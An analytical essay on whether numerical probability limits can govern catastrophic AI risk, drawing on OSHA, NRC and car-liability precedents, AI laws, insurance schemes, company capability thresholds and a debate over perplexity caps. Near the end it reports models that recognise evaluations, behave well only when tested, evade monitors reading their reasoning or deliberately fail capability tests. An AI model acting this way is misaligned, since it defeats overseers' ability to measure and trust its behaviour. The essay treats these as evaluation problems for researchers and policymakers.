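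This is good evidence that an imprecise figure can guide a regulator and survive in court. But OSHA had records of sick workers, and its benchmark is more lenient than most limits proposed for AI. Whipple (1986), in *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment*, warned that the assumptions behind estimates of one in a million a year or lower are hard to validate and likely to remain so. Whipple, who worked at the electric utilities' research institute, still valued such estimates as a language for discussing risk, because they let people see and debate one another's assumptions.

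When OSHA had too little evidence to set an exposure limit, it could seek more. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some biological effect, but they did not agree on how dangerous it was. They unanimously recommended medical checks, partly to gather the data needed to assess the risk accurately, as the Justice Department explained in a brief defending the agency. OSHA required the checks but did not set an exposure limit.

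### Costs and adequate protection at nuclear plants

The law may also prohibit the tradeoff between safety and cost that a target is supposed to make explicit. In 1985 the NRC revised its backfit rule, which governs changes to existing reactors, to require that the benefits of a change justify its costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the law barred the NRC from ever considering costs in such decisions. It also complained that the rule encouraged too much reliance on probabilistic risk assessment.

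In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the NRC must decide what "adequate protection" of the public requires without considering costs, and must impose it on every plant, whatever the owner can afford. If the NRC wants more safety than that, it may weigh the costs. The court threw out the rule because the NRC had read it as allowing costs to influence what counts as adequate. The judges quoted the benzene decision to show that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but they did not specify an acceptable level of risk. They did not rule on the complaint about risk assessment.

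The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988 to comply with this judgment, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 1989.

The ruling could limit the use of safety targets derived by comparing AI's risks and benefits. If Congress told an AI regulator to ensure adequate protection, and courts read the law in the same way, the regulator could not relax its target because a model was useful or a safeguard was expensive. The judges quoted with approval a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which reasoned that people's need for a nuclear plant does not make it safer. A target based on costs and benefits could still guide improvements beyond the legal minimum, which is roughly how the NRC uses its safety goals.

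### The Ford Pinto and other car cases

In 1972, a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on top of about $3 million in compensation. The court later cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

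The case became famous for a calculation that Ford had prepared in response to a possible regulation. Viscusi (2015) reproduces the figures in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
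| Total benefit | | | $49.6 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford's calculation was about fires after rollovers, not rear collisions. According to Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks, it was still used in court to portray the company as callous. The value placed on a life was a bigger problem here than the probability. The change would have been worthwhile at any value above about $690,000 per death. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices. The department's figure comes from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, and Viscusi thinks companies should use it too.

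In 1973, a General Motors engineer valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999, a jury heard that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, and awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

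Viscusi lists 11 punitive awards of at least $100 million in vehicle cases and says that a company's risk analysis was prominent in five of them. The list leaves out lawsuits in which an analysis helped the company or made no difference, so it does not show how often such an analysis leads to a large award. In a case not on the list, an appeals court overturned a punitive award against Ford because the seatbelt part matched what the federal traffic safety agency had found acceptable.

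Viscusi also suspects that carmakers stopped writing such analyses because of the verdicts. General Motors' 315-page report on its failure to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, which had caused at least 13 deaths, mentioned no safety study of the switch. Staff had been told to avoid the word "defect". This fits Viscusi's explanation, but a company could avoid frank discussion of safety for other reasons, such as a general fear of lawsuits.

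### Experiments with mock jurors

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether a risk analysis in itself makes jurors more punitive. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a description of a fatal car accident. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 each in compensation. A second study, with 206 people, added two scenarios.

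| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

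A company that followed the regulator's method faced a typical award ten times larger than one that did no analysis. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors anchored on the $3 million figure, and those who wanted the company to take safety more seriously felt they had to exceed it.

The fall to 76% is weaker evidence that explanations help. With about 100 people in each group, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The median award in that group was no lower than it was without an analysis.

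MacCoun's published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the findings for the sake of argument but questioned the explanation. Viscusi had attributed jurors' hostility partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the accident, and that Viscusi had not shown that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely than other participants did. They may have believed it is wrong to trade lives for money, which is a disagreement about values, not a mistake. MacCoun added that such experiments can show a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors deliberate as a group.

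Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* criticised the wider set of experiments on punitive damages and noted that Exxon had used them in litigation. The award sizes are therefore a poor guide to what a real jury would do. The direction of the effect is more credible because it matches what jurors said after the General Motors verdict.

Juries may find catastrophic risks especially difficult to judge. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that mock jurors made their largest errors in applying negligence rules when the probability was low and the potential loss was large. A sample of state judges did better.

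Viscusi's remedy is a safe harbour. If a company followed the government's procedures and its analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth the cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence but the plaintiff could not introduce it. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the regulator, and an approved analysis would protect the company against negligence claims.

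This could work for cars, because crash records limit how far a company can understate the number of deaths. For AI, the government could specify the value of a life but has no comparable records for checking a developer's estimate of the probability. In the earlier example, a developer that estimated its safeguard's benefit at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would gain legal protection for leaving it out. Banks responded to a similar incentive by lowering their estimates.

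### What AI laws and bills put into numbers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

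New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The legislature passed a version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the governor then had the bill rewritten to follow California's law more closely. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026.

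None of the three laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. They use numbers to define how severe an event must be, how quickly a company must report it and which companies they cover. Whether a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 deaths counts as a catastrophic risk depends on the meaning of "material". A court may eventually have to interpret that word, much as the Supreme Court had to interpret "significant" in the benzene case.

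Federal proposals have the same gap. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had presented to members of Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm above the thresholds in California's law (50 people or $1 billion). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

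Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the thresholds came from California law and would not absolve companies of liability, but conceded that it might be time to re-evaluate them. The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty. A judge could not tell from the draft whether a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths within a year would qualify, although the expected number of deaths would be 100.

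Members of Congress have put forward three major AI bills, which the news site Transformer compared in December 2026 in "The strongest AI bills yet". The bills would create a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no limit on the probability of harm in any of them. One bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

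### Asking insurers to price the risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason not to underestimate the risk. Letting developers choose their own safety auditors, by contrast, creates a conflict of interest.

Insurers are not yet eager to take on large AI risks. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much litigation cover as it might need, and says insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Several start-ups now offer specialised AI cover. An employee of one, writing for LawAI, left open whether insurers will make AI safer or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from liability.

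The US government already asks insurers to estimate losses from events that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the government's terrorism insurance programme. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. All but small insurers must take part, and the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

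Carpenter and colleagues argue that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001, and that many AI disasters would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to assess. They accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off other catastrophes.

This exercise provides the Hand formula's L (the size of the loss) but not its P (the probability), because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack happens. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper that Carpenter co-wrote, proposes that insurers also estimate likelihoods, but they would have no more accident data than anyone else.

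Market prices would probably be a poor guide to very small probabilities of disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but cost them their money if a specified disaster happens. With a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss on a $100 million bond is $10,000 a year. Investors would probably demand far more than that for a risk they cannot assess, so it would be hard to tell from the price whether the probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Competition between insurers would also favour the lowest estimate, as it can among banks.

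An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has less incentive to worry about the largest disasters. Trout (2024) therefore proposes that the government cover these and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, respondents would also predict one another's answers, and would earn a reward if their own answers proved more common than predicted. Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

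When estimates are poor, one advantage of a fee over a limit is that the developer has less to gain from adjusting the analysis. A small increase in the estimate may force the developer to stop if it crosses a limit, but it would raise a fee only slightly. An estimate that is ten times too low would still make the fee too low by the same factor.

### How a published target could affect a developer's liability

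If a developer published a target of 1 in 10,000 a year, courts could compare its conduct with that target. If its own analysts had estimated 1 in 1,000 and it released the model anyway, a plaintiff would have strong evidence of carelessness without proving the true risk. This is the most convincing use of an unverifiable target in court, because it requires only the company's documents. The prospect of such a lawsuit also gives the company a reason not to publish a target, or not to let its analysts write down an estimate.

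SB 53 adds to that reluctance. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that included a probability limit in its framework would turn a voluntary goal into one the state could enforce, even though the developer could not show that it was meeting the limit.

A jury might still rule against a developer that met its target. After a disaster that killed 1,000 people, a plaintiff's lawyer could present the target as proof that the company had decided in advance how many deaths to accept. In Viscusi's experiments, using the regulator's value of a life did not protect the company. A target set by law might offer more protection because the company would not have chosen it, but the experiments did not test this.

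Strict liability would avoid much of the dispute, because a developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been. Trout favours this for AI disasters. The court would not need to know the probability of the accident, and the developer could still use its risk estimates to decide which safeguards to buy. But a developer can pay only what it owns or has insured, so somebody would still have to estimate the risk of the largest disasters beforehand.

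## What AI companies and regulators use in place of probability limits

The leading AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs mainly by testing what it can do, and they describe the remaining risk in words such as "low". The European Union accepts this approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared limit on a quantity that companies can measure precisely, but that quantity is not a risk of harm.

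### How companies define capability thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second covers new weapons that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19. The other two concern AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research.

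OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also contain thresholds for biological weapons.

| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a weapon |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
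| Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these definitions includes a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's comes closest by referring to expected harm, but it gives no figure for the probability or size of that harm. OpenAI does quantify severity, counting harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

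Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also contains numbers. A model would cross it by replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was the probable cause. If developers normally increase their effective computing power 9-fold in a year, doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. These figures describe how capable AI is and how fast it improves, not how likely it is to cause a disaster.

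To test for the first threshold, a company can run an uplift study in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a threat simulation. The company still has to decide how much improvement counts as significant help.

Anthropic recommends that once a model crosses the first threshold, its developer make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments.

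According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter in that it defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. It reasoned that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said this situation had not yet arisen.

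Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months. The policy's thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons both changed between the company's two 2026 risk reports. A threshold that a company can rewrite within months does little to restrain it, even if the changes reflect better knowledge. A company could revise a probability limit just as easily, although a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be harder to present as a clarification.

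### How risk reports describe the remaining risk

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first. Reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview followed, and then Anthropic's *Risk Report* in August 2026.

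| Report | Stated risk |
|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "low" |

The ratings have changed in response to evidence, which counts in their favour. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August after cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty. But readers cannot tell from the ratings how much the risk rose. It could have gone from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

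The August report bases its conclusion on a chain of claims, which it also grades in words. It describes severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment, the report describes safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose that "very unlikely" means 2%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and 1 in 10 such models would attempt something catastrophic. The risk is then

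0.02 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250

which is eight times a target of 1 in 10,000. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000 instead, the risk is 1 in 250,000. Both readings fit the ordinary meaning of the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for comparison, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%.

Ratings in words can also rest on mistaken facts. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, to block help with biological weapons. They were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its previous report in February, and it later downgraded that report's verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's August report, noted that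 neither of the two ratings that worsened rose above "low".

The gap does not mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon. A numerical estimate made in February would not have accounted for the gap either, but correcting the estimate would have shown readers how much the missing classifiers mattered.

OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release ("Managing frontier AI risk," November 2026).

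### What the European code requires

Koessler and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, measures against the most serious risks of general-purpose AI should take account of the risks' severity and probability. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

Under the code, a company estimates the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The company may give the estimate in numbers or words, so it may describe a harm as "unlikely" and its impact as "high".

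The company also defines risk tiers for its models, which must be measurable. At least some tiers must be based on capabilities, though the company can add risk estimates. At least one must be above the model's current level. The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code does not specify an acceptable probability or the size of the safety margin that the company must add.

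The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company sets a tier at 40% success in a simulated attack and applies the stronger safeguards at 30%. If scores rise by 5 percentage points a month, the 10-point margin lasts two months. The company can check the scores and the margin without knowing how likely a real attack is at 30% or at 40%. The code makes companies think about probability, but a regulator who wants to compare two companies' risks may find them described only in words.

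### The tradeoff behind a biology filter

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too many harmless ones. It continued to block work that could also help an attacker, such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). For hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin when it released Fable 5.1 in September, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses.

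Both decisions weigh the value of helping ordinary users against the chance of helping an attacker. Suppose that the biology filter had blocked 1 million requests a year and the change lets 850,000 of them through. If each answer is worth $10 to the user, the benefit is $8.5 million a year. For a catastrophe that would do $10 billion of harm, the change breaks even if it raises the yearly probability by

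$8.5 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.085%, or about 1 in 1,200

A company that only compared costs and benefits would accept any smaller increase. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could accept less than an eighth as much, even if its models posed no other risk. Both could describe users as not "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, so an outsider can't tell from the wording which rule, if either, a company follows.

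There may be no tradeoff if the improved filter lets through only harmless requests. Showing this would require estimating how many dangerous requests the old and new versions miss.

### The case for leaving the probability out

A company can test a model's abilities before release, but the probability of an attack also depends on people the company knows little about. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. A precise probability based on that evidence would overstate how much the company knows, and could be used against it in court.

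Many decisions do not need a probability. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company should filter the model's answers whether the yearly risk without a filter is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Similarly, in aviation, the severity of a potential software failure determines how much checking developers must do.

This argument is convincing for the decision to add a safeguard, but less so for later decisions about how strict the safeguard should be and when to relax it. A tenfold difference in risk can change those later decisions, as in the biology example. A company could keep its capability thresholds and still publish a rough range of probabilities whenever it loosens a safeguard.

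### Limits on training computation

Some rules instead use the amount of computation that went into training a model, which a company can measure easily but which is only loosely related to danger. Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ in its definition of a frontier model.

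Developers are learning to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the most advanced models may therefore fall below California's threshold, depending on how the law counts computation from earlier versions and later training.

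### How perplexity works

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

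A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the i-th token of a text the probability pᵢ before seeing it, its perplexity over N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, called the log-perplexity or loss, is 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

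Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) includes some of them. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that produced major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
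| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These small differences accumulate over a text. On a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text about 3 million (e^15) times the probability that GPT-4 does.

### The argument for a perplexity limit

Pachocki proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could cover abilities nobody has thought to test for.

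An auditor with access to the model and the test data could repeat the measurement, which nobody can do with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. But it is unclear where the limit should be. Core damage frequency is a useful surrogate for deaths because analysts can model what happens after a reactor core melts. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens at a log-perplexity of 0.70, and Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear there. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

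Such a limit could soon take effect. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a company would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

The measurements come from a fixed data set from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data set is small. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, worried that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

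### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well, which can make it much more capable while barely changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, and Faisal gives the figures.

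| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss implies at least a certain level of ability, but a higher loss does not imply that a model is weak. Mowshowitz similarly points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly.

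A cap could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov warns that the pattern may not carry over, and developers under a cap would put more effort into other methods, so the delay could be shorter.

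That shift in effort may itself be dangerous. Kaplan expects a cap to push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time to find better training methods. A company could then stay within the limit while the risk increased.

Companies could also change the reported figure without changing what the model can do. Suppose two companies' models give a passage the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 120, but one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180.

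| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 130 | 180 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 120 ÷ 130 = 0.92 | 120 ÷ 180 = 0.67 |

Only the second company would have crossed a limit of 0.70, although both models predict the passage equally well. A company near the limit could therefore use longer tokens to avoid crossing it. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* also notes that changing the vocabulary changes the score. Davidmanheim says this is already a problem when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word.

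Regulators could make companies' perplexity scores mostly comparable by averaging over characters instead of tokens and having an auditor test every model on the same secret texts. But perplexity would still be an average, so one important change can barely affect it. If a model raises the probability of one crucial token in a 10,000-token text from 1% to 99%, its log-perplexity falls by only ln 99 ÷ 10,000, or less than 0.0005. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, concluded that developers should not blindly trust perplexity even for choosing between models.

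Kaplan has strong evidence against a limit on perplexity alone. But Pachocki always intended to combine perplexity with other measurements, and a fast-falling loss could still be a useful warning that new abilities are coming. Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

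### Whether AI tests remain valid as targets

Kaplan's alternative and the companies' capability thresholds both depend on tests that can stop being informative. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then largely stopped reporting their scores. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is hard to score much above 93% without cheating. No model would have honestly reached a threshold of 95%, and GPT-4 would have crossed a threshold of 85%, which could not have distinguished it from later models.

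Tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem. Models score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the results can no longer show further progress. In August, the company still rated the risk as "low" but was less confident in that rating. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected.

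Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects models' awareness of being tested to increase as perplexity falls.

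Test results can support a much weaker safety claim if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a dangerous action. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would act elsewhere, only 300 tests are informative, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

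Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, using the probabilities a model assigns to existing text. A model has less opportunity to hide its ability in this measurement than in a test of whether a finished model can evade a monitor, which a capable model might deliberately fail. But perplexity can't show what the finished model will do, because that depends heavily on later training.
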